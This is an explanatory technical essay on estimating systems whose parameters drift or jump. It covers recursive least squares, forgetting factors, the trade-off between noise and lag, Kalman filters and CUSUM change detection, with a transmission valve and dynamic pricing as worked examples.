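# Tracking a system that changes faster than it can be identified

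## Learning a system from its inputs and outputs

System identification means building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. The control theorist Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, traces the name to a 1956 paper by Lotfi Zadeh and many of the basic results to statistics. Engineers need such models because a controller, meaning any device or rule that chooses a system's inputs, usually works only as well as the model behind it. In the related field of adaptive control, the controller adjusts itself while it runs, because the system's behaviour is unknown at the start or changes over time.

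If a system stays the same while someone records its inputs and outputs, collecting more data solves most problems because it gives a better model. When the system is changing, old records describe behaviour that has since altered, and recent records are too few to average out the measurement error.

### A valve and a market

Take a hydraulic valve in a car's transmission. MathWorks' *Line Fitting with Online Recursive Least Squares Estimation*, a worked example with simulated data from the company that makes the MATLAB software, treats the valve's pressure as a straight line with some error:

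y = k·u + b + e

The input u is a command between 0 and 1, the output y is the pressure in bar, and e is a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar. When the engine is cold, the slope k is 70 and the offset b is −15. (The line applies only above an input of about 0.21. Below that the cold valve sits in a dead band.)

Collect the known quantities in one list, φ = (u, 1), and the unknown ones in another, θ = (k, b). The equation becomes

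y = φᵀθ + e

where φᵀθ means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add". The list φ is the regressor, the entries of θ are the parameters, and the variance of e is the noise variance σ², which for the valve is 0.0025.

The same form also describes how sales depend on price. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) study a seller whose sales equal α + β·price + noise, where β is negative because higher prices reduce sales. The regressor is (1, price) and the parameters are (α, β). For systems with memory, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) include past outputs and inputs in φ and keep the rest of the equation the same in their standard textbook, *Adaptive Control*.

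### Why one measurement is not enough

At u = 0.5 the cold valve gives about 20 bar, but so would a valve with k = 50 and b = −5, or one with k = 40 and b = 0. One reading gives only one equation for the two unknowns, k and b. A second reading at a different input determines both, but noise in the readings makes the values slightly wrong.

Averaging reduces the noise, but high precision takes many readings. Suppose n readings at the same input have independent errors, each with variance σ². The sum of the errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and a typical error of σ/√n. A single valve reading is typically off by 0.05 bar, and an average of 100 readings by 0.005 bar. Reducing the error another tenfold would take 10,000 readings in total.

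According to Ljung, the variance of an estimated model generally falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. A better method of calculation does not get around this, because the Cramér–Rao inequality, which Ljung cites, sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator (one whose errors average to zero). For repeated measurements of a fixed quantity with bell-curve noise, that minimum is exactly σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Extra parameters increase the random part of the error. By one of the formulas Ljung lists, a model with 10 parameters fitted to 100 records will have a mean squared error about 22% larger on fresh data than on those records.

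### Inputs that reveal the parameters

More readings help separate k from b only if the input varies. If the valve stays at u = 0.5 for a year, the readings will give the average pressure very precisely but won't separate the two parameters, because raising k by 1 and lowering b by 0.5 leaves the predicted pressure at that setting unchanged. If the valve switches between 0.4 and 0.6, the pressure alternates between about 13 and 27 bar. The difference of 14 bar over an input change of 0.2 gives a slope k of about 70, and the offset b follows.

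Engineers call an input that keeps doing this persistently exciting. The definition in Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, requires a window length N and two positive numbers α and β (unrelated to the seller's) such that, for every starting step j,

αI ≤ φ(j)φ(j)ᵀ + … + φ(j+N)φ(j+N)ᵀ ≤ βI

where I is the identity matrix. The sum measures how much the regressors in the window reveal about each combination of parameters. The left-hand inequality demands at least the amount α about every combination, in every window, however late it starts. One good experiment at the beginning does not qualify.

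The more parameters a system has, the richer the input must be to identify them. Goel and colleagues note that a single sine wave can identify two parameters, and white noise (a fresh random value at each step) can identify any number. They also tested a system that obeyed y(t) = 0.4·y(t−1) + 0.8·u(t−1). With the input held constant, the prediction error went to zero, but the two parameter estimates settled on wrong values. The mistake would have shown up in the predictions only after the input changed.

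In practice, controlling a system well makes it harder to learn. Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022) point out in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* that a well-regulated system barely moves, so its records consist mostly of noise. Similarly, a bank that keeps one interest rate for a long time knows how many borrowers accept that rate, but may know little about how many would accept any other. Keskin and Zeevi warn that if a seller always charges the price that looks best on current estimates, without deliberately varying it, those estimates may never reach the true values.

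### Recursive least squares

The usual way to estimate θ is least squares: choose the values that make the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual outputs as small as possible. Doing this afresh after every reading would mean storing and reprocessing the whole record. Recursive least squares (RLS) gets the same answer, apart from a starting effect that fades, by carrying forward only the current estimate θ̂ and a matrix P. For constant parameters it consists of two equations:

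θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + P(t)φ(t) · (y(t) − φ(t)ᵀθ̂(t−1))

P(t) = P(t−1) − P(t−1)φ(t)φ(t)ᵀP(t−1) / (1 + φ(t)ᵀP(t−1)φ(t))

In the first equation, φ(t)ᵀθ̂(t−1) is the output predicted from the old estimate, and the bracket is the prediction error. The gain P(t)φ(t) converts this error, a single number in bar or units sold, into a correction for each parameter. The correction is large for parameters that are still uncertain and that the current input gives information about.

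The second equation keeps track of that uncertainty. The term after the minus sign is what the new reading removes. An equivalent form is easier to read:

P(t)⁻¹ = P(t−1)⁻¹ + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

So the inverse of P accumulates information from every reading and never loses any. If the noise is white, σ²P is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimation error, which is why P is called the covariance matrix. Landau and colleagues suggest starting with P at about 1,000 times the identity matrix when nothing is known about the parameters, so that the first readings count heavily, and at less than 1 times the identity when a decent estimate already exists.

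With a single parameter and φ always equal to 1, the method reduces to a running average, and P(t) is 1/t. The tenth reading moves the estimate by a tenth of the prediction error, and the ten-thousandth by a ten-thousandth of it. Goel and colleagues prove that P also shrinks to zero in the general case if the regressors are persistently exciting.

A shrinking gain is right for a fixed system, because after 10,000 readings one more deserves very little weight, and a large gain would only let noise back in. It fails for a changing system because the estimator, in the words of Schlor and colleagues, "loses its adaptivity and stops updating", even if the parameters have changed. The second equation, which gives P, does not contain y, so prediction errors cannot increase P, however large they become.

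### How parameters move

Parameters can change because the system itself changes. Landau and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm that picks up a different load and a machine spool whose inertia changes as it runs. They also note that most linear models approximate nonlinear systems, so moving a system to a new operating point changes its parameters even if nothing inside it has changed. A seller who doubles the price may face a different β for that reason alone.

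Three simple patterns cover most of the theory. A random walk adds an independent random step of mean zero and variance q at each instant, so that θ(t) = θ(t−1) + w(t); q is the drift variance. A ramp moves the parameter by the same amount c every step. A jump leaves it constant until some unknown moment and then shifts it by an amount Δ. Here is what each does to the running average, the one-parameter case of RLS, leaving aside measurement noise, which contributes a further variance of σ²/n:

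| Pattern of change | Error of the running average after n steps |
|---|---|
| Random walk, step variance q | variance of about qn/3 |
| Ramp, c per step | about cn/2 |
| Jump of Δ after step m | Δ·m/n |

If the parameter follows a random walk or a ramp, the average's error eventually grows with every new reading. After a jump, the error shrinks slowly. If the parameter jumps after 1,000 steps, the average takes 1,000 more steps to move halfway to the new value and 9,000 more to move nine tenths of the way.

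The valve's pressure is close to a linear function of its input u. As the engine warms up over 900 seconds, the slope falls from 70 to 50 and the offset rises from −15 to −13, so the pressure at u = 0.5 drops from 20 bar to 12. At ten readings a second, 100 readings take ten seconds, and their average describes the valve as it was about five seconds ago. If the pressure drops at a steady rate, that average is off by roughly 0.044 bar, about nine times the 0.005 bar of noise left after averaging. The standard remedy is a forgetting factor, which gives old readings less weight. Its drawbacks include covariance windup, the runaway growth of the covariance matrix P when the inputs no longer excite the system enough.

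None of the patterns describes real change accurately. The random walk is the most widely used because it keeps the mathematics simple. If the noise and drift are normally distributed with known variances, the Kalman filter, a close relative of RLS, is the optimal estimator. MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation* gives the filter's recursion, which adds the drift variance to P at each step and so keeps the gain from dying away. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) objects that the variance of a random-walk parameter goes to infinity with time, which happens with few physical or economic quantities. This flaw matters little over a short horizon.

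Parameters that jump need a different model. *Regression Filtration with Resetting to Provide Exponential Convergence of MRAC for Plants* (2021) treats them as constant between unknown instants at which they step to new values. One jump can make the whole record worthless, yet Keskin and Zeevi prove in *Chasing Demand* that a seller setting prices can hold revenue losses substantially lower in a market that changes in bursts than in one that changes smoothly. The seller can detect a burst and start again, while gradual change can go unnoticed and keep costing money.

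All three patterns assume that the values in θ change while the equation keeps its form. Landau and colleagues call a version of this the fundamental hypothesis of adaptive control, which holds that for any possible parameter values, a controller with one fixed structure will work if given the right settings. If a new variable starts to affect the system, or an old one stops affecting it, no estimate of θ is right, however good the tracking.

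### The learning loop

People usually estimate a system's parameters to decide how to act on it. They measure the system, update a model of it, choose an action, take it, and measure again. This cycle is the learning loop. In adaptive control, an inner feedback loop corrects the output from moment to moment, and the learning loop runs outside it, retuning the controller as the system changes.

A simulation in Landau and colleagues' textbook shows the benefit of the outer loop. Partway through a run, the natural frequency of the simulated machine drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. An ordinary controller tuned to the old value performs badly from then on. An adaptive controller's performance drops at first, then mostly recovers. A robust controller with fixed settings performs acceptably throughout, though its response before the change is slightly slower. A fixed design can therefore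 handle change without learning, but only within a limited range.

Loop delay, which occurs in machines and elsewhere, is the time between a change in the system and the first action that takes the change into account. It includes the wait for a measurement, the further measurements needed to tell a change from noise, and the time to update the model, decide and act. Better instruments and faster computers shorten the delay but cannot eliminate it. If a parameter follows a random walk and the loop takes D steps, then even with perfect measurements the action uses a value whose error has variance qD, where q is the variance the walk adds per step. A parameter that changes at a steady rate is easier to track, because an estimator that has measured the rate can extrapolate.

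A long record therefore helps reduce the effect of noise, but keeping up with change requires a short record and a quick feedback loop. When the system changes slowly, a record can usually be long enough to handle the noise and still short enough to keep up. The question is whether there is a rate of change beyond which no estimator can identify a system and no controller can steer it, and whether an economy that AI systems run and keep rebuilding could exceed that rate.

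## Forgetting old data against averaging out noise

The running average loses track of a changing parameter because its gain shrinks towards zero. A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, prevents this. At each new reading, the estimator multiplies the weight of every old reading by λ, so a reading k steps old counts λᵏ times as much as the newest one. With λ = 0.99, a reading from 100 steps ago has 37% of its original weight, and one from 500 steps ago has less than 1%. Landau and colleagues give 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values, which correspond to a memory length, 1/(1−λ), of 20 to 100 readings.

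In RLS only the equation for P changes:

P(t)⁻¹ = λP(t−1)⁻¹ + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

Old information now leaks away while new readings add to it. With one parameter and φ always equal to 1, P⁻¹ settles at 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1−λ), so the gain settles at 1−λ. Call this number μ. The update becomes

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + μ(y(t) − θ̂(t−1))

With λ = 0.99, each reading moves the estimate 1% of the way from its old value to the reading.

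The gain starts near 1 rather than at μ and falls roughly as 1/t, like the gain of the running average, until it levels off. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) prove for a broad class of tracking problems that when drift is slow compared with noise, a gain that steps down to its best constant value reaches the lowest error sooner than one held at that value from the beginning.

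### Noise error and lag error

Suppose one parameter follows a random walk with drift variance q, and every reading shows it directly, plus independent noise of variance σ². Put y(t) = θ(t) + e(t) and θ(t) = θ(t−1) + w(t) into the update. The tracking error ε(t) = θ̂(t) − θ(t) then obeys

ε(t) = (1−μ)(ε(t−1) − w(t)) + μe(t)

Each step removes a fraction μ of the old error, but brings in most of the newest drift and a little of the newest noise. These pieces are independent, so their variances add. Once the error has settled to a constant variance V,

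V = (1−μ)²(V + q) + μ²σ²

and solving for V gives

V = μσ²/(2−μ) + (1−μ)²q/(μ(2−μ)) ≈ σ²μ/2 + q/(2μ)

where the approximation holds for small μ.

The noise error, σ²μ/2, equals the variance of a plain average of 2/μ readings. The lag error, q/(2μ), comes from the age of the data. The readings in the estimate are on average about 1/μ steps old, and in that time the variance of the walk grows by q/μ, about half of which the estimate already reflects. A longer memory reduces the noise error and increases the lag error by the same factor.

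*Real-time system identification of superconducting cavities with a recursive least-squares algorithm* (2023) shows the trade-off in a simulation of a cavity, a metal chamber that accelerates particles. Two of the cavity's parameters double between the millionth and the two-millionth iteration. With a short memory, the estimates follow the change but jitter. With a memory of 100,000 iterations, they are much smoother and still follow it closely, because the change is spread over ten times as many iterations.

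### The best memory length

The product of the noise error and the lag error is σ²q/4, whatever μ is. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is

μ = √q/σ

and the least mean-square error is σ√q. When q is not small compared with σ², the exact equation for V gives a slightly different answer: the best μ solves μ² + (q/σ²)μ = q/σ², and the least error is μσ².

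With σ = 1 the numbers are as follows. The typical error is the square root of the mean-square error.

| Drift per step, √q | Steps for the walk to move as far as one reading's error | Best memory length | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | under 2 | 0.79 |

In the bottom row averaging has almost stopped helping, since a single raw reading has an error of 1.

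For slow drift, the best memory length is the square root of the number in the second column. A parameter that takes 10,000 steps to wander as far as one reading's error may look almost constant, but the estimator should still rely mainly on about the last 100 readings. Its typical error is then about 0.1 times that of a single reading, the same as for a plain average of 100 readings of a constant, and a longer record does not improve it. If the parameter really were constant, averaging 10,000 readings would reduce the typical error to 0.01 times that of a single reading.

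By the same reasoning, Landau and colleagues' range of 0.95 to 0.99 is best for a parameter whose typical step is between 1% and 5% of the noise in a reading.

A small mistake in memory length adds little error. A memory twice or half the best length raises the mean-square error by 25% and the typical error by 12%. A tenfold mistake more than doubles the typical error. With drift of 0.01, for example, a memory of either 10 or 1,000 steps gives a typical error of about 0.22. Avoiding such mistakes when q is unknown is a separate problem.

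If noise and drift are normally distributed, no method can improve on exponential forgetting by getting below σ√q, because for a single parameter the gain of the optimal Kalman filter settles at exactly the best μ. Old readings describe a parameter that has since moved by an unpredictable amount, and no calculation can recover that amount from them.

### Steady change

Now let the parameter move by the same amount d every step. The tracking error settles at a constant −(1−μ)d/μ, so the estimate trails behind by about d/μ. (That is the distance the parameter covers in one memory length.) Adding the noise gives

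mean-square error ≈ σ²μ/2 + (d/μ)²

The mean squared error is smallest at μ = (4d²/σ²)^(1/3), where noise contributes two thirds of it and lag one third. Its value there is about 1.19·σ^(4/3)·d^(2/3). With σ = 1, the typical error, which is the square root of this value, is 0.11 for a slope of d = 0.001 per step and 0.23 for a slope of 0.01.

The estimator tracks a ramp less accurately than a random walk with steps of the same size. With steps of 0.01, the typical error was 0.23 for the ramp and 0.10 for the walk, because the ramp's steps all go in one direction and add up. After 100 steps, the ramp has moved by 1 and the walk by about 0.1.

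In the warming valve, pressure falls by about 0.0009 bar between readings, and the noise in a reading is 0.05 bar. The formula gives a best memory of about nine readings, roughly one second, with a typical error of 0.014 bar. The average of the last 100 readings used far more data but was off by about 0.044 bar, three times as much.

Anyone who knows only the size of the steps should expect the same error as for a ramp. Cutler and colleagues assume that the mean-square step is at most Δ² and nothing about its direction. Their error bound has the same form as the ramp's, with a noise term proportional to the gain and a drift term proportional to (Δ/gain)², so its minimum over the gain is again proportional to Δ^(2/3). *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) gets the same powers by limiting the sum of squared movements over the whole run, and proves that in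 a simple Gaussian model no estimator can improve on them in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

A steady ramp is not the worst case for an estimator that fits a line instead of a level. Fitting a line removes the lag entirely, but the extra unknown makes the estimate noisier. The newest point on a line fitted to the last L readings has a noise variance of about 4σ²/L, compared with σ²/L for their average. For the valve, a line fitted to 100 readings would have a typical error of 0.01 bar, somewhat better than the best exponential filter. If the slope drifts, the fitted slope lags behind it, and the same trade-off between lag and noise applies to estimating the slope.

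The random-walk formula also applies to rare jumps, because the derivation of V used only the variance of the steps. A parameter that jumps by +1 or −1 once in 10,000 steps on average has q = 0.0001, so it has the same best μ and mean-square error as one that moves by 0.01 every step. Consistent with this, *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that when a parameter jumps at a rate proportional to ε, the mean-square error is of order μ + ε/μ, whose two terms balance when ε is of order μ².

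The average hides how much the error varies over time. Between jumps the error is about 0.07, all of it noise. Just after a jump it is about 1, and it takes about 230 steps to fall to 0.1. An estimator that detects the jump and restarts can recover sooner. Keskin and Zeevi's seller uses this method to profit from a market that changes in bursts.

### Exponential or sliding window

An alternative to forgetting gradually is to average only the last L readings. The noise variance is then σ²/L, compared with σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ) for exponential forgetting, so the two are equal when L = (1+λ)/(1−λ). A forgetting factor of 0.99 has the same noise variance as a window of 199 readings.

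When the system follows a random walk, the sliding window's lag error is about qL/3. At the best window length, its mean-square error is 1.15·σ√q, 15% above that of exponential forgetting. When the system follows a ramp, the two methods have the same minimum error. The lag error then depends only on the average age of the data, which is the same for both methods when their noise is the same.

Sadiki, Triki and Slock, in *Window Optimization Issues in Recursive Least-Squares Adaptive Filtering and Tracking*, compared the windows for estimating several parameters at once. For current values, exponential forgetting generally tracked better than the sliding window, which takes about twice the computation. A combined window, exponential with a sudden drop at a fixed age, did better still. The sliding window did better than exponential forgetting when the estimate could be delayed. For the parameter's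 value half a window ago, the sliding window has readings on both sides of that moment, and its lag error under a random walk falls to a quarter. This delayed estimate is useful for studying past changes, but not for a controller that has to act immediately.

### Several parameters

Most systems have more than one parameter and a regressor that varies. Let the n parameters drift with a covariance matrix Q per step, and let S be the average of φφᵀ, which measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction. For RLS with a constant forgetting factor,

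covariance of the tracking error ≈ ½(μσ²S⁻¹ + Q/μ)

This is the matrix version of the one-parameter formula. The noise error is largest in the directions that the inputs excite least. Q is usually written as γ² times a fixed matrix, where the small number γ represents the speed of drift. The error is then of order μ + γ²/μ.

Guo, Ljung and Priouret analysed RLS with a forgetting factor in 1993. In *Performance analysis of general tracking algorithms* (1995), Guo and Ljung covered a family of estimators that includes RLS, the Kalman filter and least mean squares (LMS), a simpler method that uses μφ as its gain and needs no matrix P. Exact expressions for the error are complicated, so they derived approximate ones that hold from the first step, with an explicit bound on the approximation error. The bound becomes negligible compared with μ + γ²/μ as μ goes to zero.

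The formula holds only under several conditions. Without noise or drift, the estimation error must shrink at a geometric rate, since no performance formula makes sense otherwise. Guo and Ljung's *Exponential stability of general tracking algorithms* (1995) covers this condition, which requires inputs that keep exciting every direction. The regressors may depend on their own past, but the dependence must fade with time. Noise and drift must have mean zero and be unpredictable from earlier data. Finally, μ must be small, which in practice means a memory much longer than the number of parameters. An estimator with 100 parameters and a memory of 100 readings has hardly more data than unknowns, so the formula does not describe it.

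Campi (1994), in *Performance of RLS Identification Algorithms with Forgetting Factor*, proves a weaker guarantee under weaker conditions. The noise can be correlated from step to step and the drift can have trends or seasons, and the mean-square tracking error still stays bounded as long as λ stays above a critical value. This value can be closer to 1 when excitation is weaker. Below it, the proof gives no guarantee and covariance windup may occur. Campi also objects to some earlier results because they showed only that large errors are improbable, which doesn't rule out rare bursts of wildly wrong estimates.

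Prediction error grows with the number of parameters, n. If the inputs are independent with unit variance and every parameter drifts equally fast, the error variance of the predictions exceeds the noise variance by about nσ√q. With σ = 1 and a drift of √q = 0.01 per step, ten parameters add 0.1 to a noise variance of 1.

A single forgetting factor also has to work for parameters that drift at different speeds. Suppose the inputs excite two parameters equally, again with σ = 1, and one drifts by 0.1 a step and the other by 0.001. A memory of about 14 steps, close to the best length for the fast parameter alone, minimises their total error. The best length for the slow parameter is 1,000 steps, which gives a typical error of 0.03. With 14 steps its error is about 0.19, six times as large, because the shorter memory averages out less noise.

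Nazin and Ljung (2002), in *Asymptotically Optimal Smoothing of Averaged LMS for Regression Parameter Tracking*, work out when this loss disappears. A single scalar gain reaches the lowest possible error only if Q is proportional to S⁻¹. Otherwise the estimator needs a matrix gain fitted to the drift, as in the Kalman filter. They also show that when drift is slow, running plain LMS and then smoothing its estimates with a suitable matrix gives the same limiting accuracy as the Kalman filter with less computation. No estimator can beat that accuracy when the noise and drift are normally distributed. So in this setting, once the algorithm is good enough, better data would lower the error floor but a faster computer would not.

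### More sensors and faster readings

Suppose m sensors measure the same parameter at every step with independent errors. Averaging them divides the noise variance by m. How much that helps depends on how the parameter moves:

| Parameter | Mean-square error falls in proportion to | Sensors needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, fixed number of steps | 1/m | 4 |
| Ramp | 1/m^(2/3) | 8 |
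| Random walk | 1/√m | 16 |

Adding sensors helps least when the system drifts as a random walk, because the estimator has to split the gain in accuracy between reducing noise and shortening its memory. With drift of 0.01 and σ = 1, going from 1 sensor to 16 reduces the best memory from 100 steps to 25 and the typical error from 0.10 to 0.05. If the memory stayed at 100 steps, the lag error would not change.

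Reading one sensor m times as often is equivalent to using m sensors, provided the errors stay independent. The same calculation shows how many more readings are needed to keep up with a faster system. If the same random walk runs ten times as fast, the drift variance per step is ten times as large, and ten times as many independent readings bring σ√q back to its old value. A ramp that becomes ten times as steep also requires ten times as many independent readings.

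Averaging cannot remove error that the sensors share, for example because they all use the same faulty reference. Under a random walk, if even one sixteenth of the noise variance is common to all sensors, averaging cannot halve the typical error.

Errors that persist over time have a similar effect. Khodadadian considers noise whose correlation falls by a factor χ with each step and finds that its contribution to the error grows by a factor of up to (1+χ)/(1−χ). For χ = 0.9, if the memory is much longer than the correlation lasts, the noise behaves as if its variance were 19 times as large, and the typical error under a random walk roughly doubles. If the correlation lasts much longer than the memory, averaging the readings barely reduces the noise. This limits the benefit of faster sampling, because readings taken closer together usually have more similar errors.

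A network of sensors may also be able to identify all the parameters when each sensor's inputs excite only some directions and no sensor could identify them all alone. Gan, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of FFLS-based Diffusion Adaptive Filter Under Cooperative Excitation Condition*, prove that a network of forgetting-factor estimators is stable when the sensors jointly meet an excitation condition. Their proof does not assume that the regressors are independent or statistically stationary, and it also covers networks whose links switch at random. *Tracking analysis of compressed-communication distributed adaptive estimation for time-varying parameters* (2026) extends the analysis of drifting parameters to networks that compress the messages between sensors.

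### Delay

So far the estimate has served its purpose as soon as the latest reading arrived. If an action takes effect D steps after the last reading behind it, the random walk's drift during the delay adds its variance, Dq:

mean-square error when the action takes effect ≈ σ√q + Dq

No filter can remove the term Dq, because the steps the walk takes after the last reading are independent of the record. The best forecast of the parameter is therefore the latest estimate.

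The two terms are equal when the delay D is σ/√q, which is also the best memory length. Delay adds little error when it is much shorter than the memory, but accounts for most of the error when it is much longer. With σ = 1 and drift of 0.1 per step, the best memory is about 10 steps and the typical error without delay is 0.31. A delay of 10 steps raises the error to 0.44, and 50 steps raises it to 0.77. When the delay exceeds about 90 steps, the filtered estimate is less accurate than a single raw reading taken at the moment of action.

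At a delay of 50 steps, using 16 sensors instead of one reduces the typical error from 0.77 to 0.72, and perfect sensors would reduce it only to 0.71. Cutting the delay to 10 steps, still with one sensor, reduces the error to 0.44.

The delay term, Dq, also responds differently from σ√q when the system speeds up. If the walk runs ten times as fast, taking ten times as many readings keeps σ√q at its old level. Dq still grows tenfold, and only a loop ten times as fast can bring it back down.

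## Setting the memory when the rate of change is unknown

The best memory length depends on the drift variance q, which people who track real systems rarely know. They have to estimate it from the same noisy readings they use to estimate the parameter.

A large prediction error can come from noise or from a change in the system. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the parameter jumps about once in 10,000 readings, and the latest reading is 3 away from its predicted value. Noise alone produces an error at least that large about 27 times in 10,000 readings, so this one is probably noise. The next reading helps to show which it was, because after a jump of 3 it would also be about 3 off in the same direction. Smaller jumps take more readings to confirm. The average of n errors has a standard error of 1/√n, so a jump of 0.5 is three standard errors from zero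 after 36 readings, and a jump of 0.1 only after 900.

Slow random drift is harder still to measure. If noise and drift follow normal distributions, even the best estimate of q after 32 memory lengths is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size raises the mean-square tracking error by only about 3%. But with σ = 1 and drift of 0.01 per step, 32 memory lengths are 3,200 readings, and q may change during that time.

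Even this result relies on the random-walk model, in which every step has the same variance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) assumes nothing about how the system moves. It notes that the error due to drift then cannot be estimated from the data, because there is only one reading from each state.

### Assuming a drift variance

The simplest approach is to guess q and run a Kalman filter. For one parameter that every reading shows directly, each step has four parts:

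P⁻(t) = P(t−1) + q

K(t) = P⁻(t) / (P⁻(t) + σ²)

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + K(t)(y(t) − θ̂(t−1))

P(t) = (1 − K(t))P⁻(t)

P is the calculated variance of the estimate's error. The first line increases it because the parameter may have moved since the last reading. The second line sets the gain K, which is large when the estimate's uncertainty is large compared with the noise. The third line corrects the estimate, and the fourth reduces P to account for the new reading. As in RLS, the prediction errors do not affect P, so the filter never corrects a wrong guess for q.

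*Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) shows that RLS with a forgetting factor λ is a Kalman filter whose assumed drift variance at each step is (1/λ − 1)P. Ordinary RLS assumes no drift. In the one-parameter case, setting λ = 0.99 means assuming that the parameter moves by about 1% of the noise at each step, so picking a forgetting factor is also a guess at q. With several parameters, the assumed drift is largest in the directions where the estimate is least certain, whether or not the parameters move more there. This is one way to explain covariance windup.

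The table shows what a wrong guess costs when σ = 1 and the true drift is 0.01 per step.

| Assumed drift variance | Memory length | Actual typical error | Typical error according to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too small | about 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Correct | about 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 times too large | about 10 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The gain depends on the square root of q, so a hundredfold mistake in q makes the memory wrong by a factor of ten and the mean-square error five times too large. Nazin and Ljung's formula for a scalar gain gives the same factor for several parameters. If the guess is too small, the estimate is smooth but late, and P understates the error sevenfold. If the guess is too large, the estimate is noisy and P overstates the error. Stenlund and Gustafsson, in *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation*, say that choosing the drift variance correctly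 is unrealistic and that engineers often choose it just to get the filter speed they want.

Successive prediction errors are uncorrelated when the gain is right. In the first row of the table their correlation is about +0.05, because the estimate lags and repeatedly misses in the same direction. In the last row it is about −0.05, because the estimate follows the noise. The user can therefore tell from the sign which way to change q, but a correlation of 0.05 is two standard errors from zero only after nearly 2,000 readings.

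### Forgetting more when predictions get worse

Another approach is to change λ while the estimator runs. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting Based on the F-Test* (Mohseni and Bernstein, 2022) proposes a rule that compares two sets of past prediction errors, for example the latest 11 and the latest 81. If the system has not changed and the errors are normally distributed, the ratio of two independent sample variances follows the F-distribution. The user chooses a small probability α and looks up the critical value that the ratio would exceed by chance with that probability.

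Let r be the square root of the short-run variance divided by the long-run variance, and r_c the square root of the critical value. The rule is

λ = 1 / (1 + η·max(r − r_c, 0))

where η, at most 1, sets the strength of the response. With these window lengths and α = 0.001, r_c is about 1.8. While r stays below that, λ is 1 and the estimator forgets nothing. If recent errors are 2.5 times as large as the long-run ones and η = 1, λ drops to about 0.6, so every old reading loses 40% of its weight in one step. (The short window lies inside the long one, so the two variances are not independent, and false alarms are rarer than α suggests.)

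Mohseni and Bernstein tested the rule on a simulated mass on a spring with friction. After 100 steps the spring became ten times as stiff and the friction fell to a hundredth of its old value. The estimators used a random input and an output with noise of variance 0.05 to estimate the system's five coefficients. In the run shown in detail, the F-test estimates reached the new values in under 20 steps, and in most of 1,000 repeated runs they did so within 50 steps. RLS with a constant λ of 0.99 had not converged by step 200.

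That comparison favours the new rule, because at step 200 a little over a quarter of the total weight under λ = 0.99 still lay on readings from the old system. A constant factor of 0.9 would have recovered much sooner, with noisier estimates. The comparison with an older variable-forgetting rule is more informative. The older rule forgets whenever the short-run error exceeds the long-run error at all, which amounts to setting α at about 0.5. It settled eight steps sooner than the new rule after the change, but at step 80, when nothing had changed, it was discarding data in 26% of the runs.

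The F-test responds to a sudden rise in errors, whatever the cause. If a sensor becomes noisier, r rises and the estimator discards data, even though more noise requires more averaging. If a parameter drifts slowly, both variances rise together and r stays near 1, so λ can stay at 1 while the estimate falls behind.

### Detecting a jump

A change detector separates the two tasks. The estimator keeps a long memory, and a separate test looks for jumps in its prediction errors. The usual test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

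S(t) = max(S(t−1) + ε(t) − ν, 0)

where ε(t) is the prediction error and ν is a small allowance. When S exceeds a threshold h, the test raises an alarm and S returns to zero. Without a jump, the errors average zero, so ν keeps pulling the sum back to the floor. After an upward jump of Δ, the sum grows by about Δ − ν per step and reaches the threshold after roughly h/(Δ − ν) steps. A second sum with the sign of the errors reversed catches downward jumps.

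A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures below come from a standard approximation for one sum, with independent normal errors, σ = 1 and ν = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Average readings between false alarms | Average delay, jump of 1 | Average delay, jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 20 | 7 |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so accepting twice the delay makes false alarms far rarer. Even with the best ν, the delay grows roughly as 1/Δ², so a jump a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect.

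For the parameter that jumps by +1 or −1 once in 10,000 steps, a constant memory of 100 needs about 260 steps after a jump to bring the typical error, noise included, down to 0.1. With h = 10, the detector reacts after about 25 steps and a fresh average needs another 100 readings, about 125 steps in total. With h = 5, the detector reacts faster, but its two sums together would give about 20 false alarms for every real jump, and each false alarm would throw away good data.

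The detector also needs a slow estimator. If the memory is 10, the estimate makes up most of a jump of 1 within a few steps, so the errors shrink before their sum reaches 5.

Stenlund and Gustafsson combined CUSUM with three estimators of a straight line. The line's slope jumped twice, and the alarm came one step after each jump. At each alarm they multiplied the slope's entry in the covariance matrix by 10, which made the estimates converge faster, most noticeably when the input had been varying too little. They knew in advance that only the slope would change. In Lai and Bernstein's terms, such a reset is a Kalman filter whose assumed drift rises suddenly at the alarm.

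### Running several memories at once

A user can run several estimators with different memories on the same readings and see which predicts best. The memories can be quite far apart, because one that is half or twice the best length adds only 12% to the typical error.

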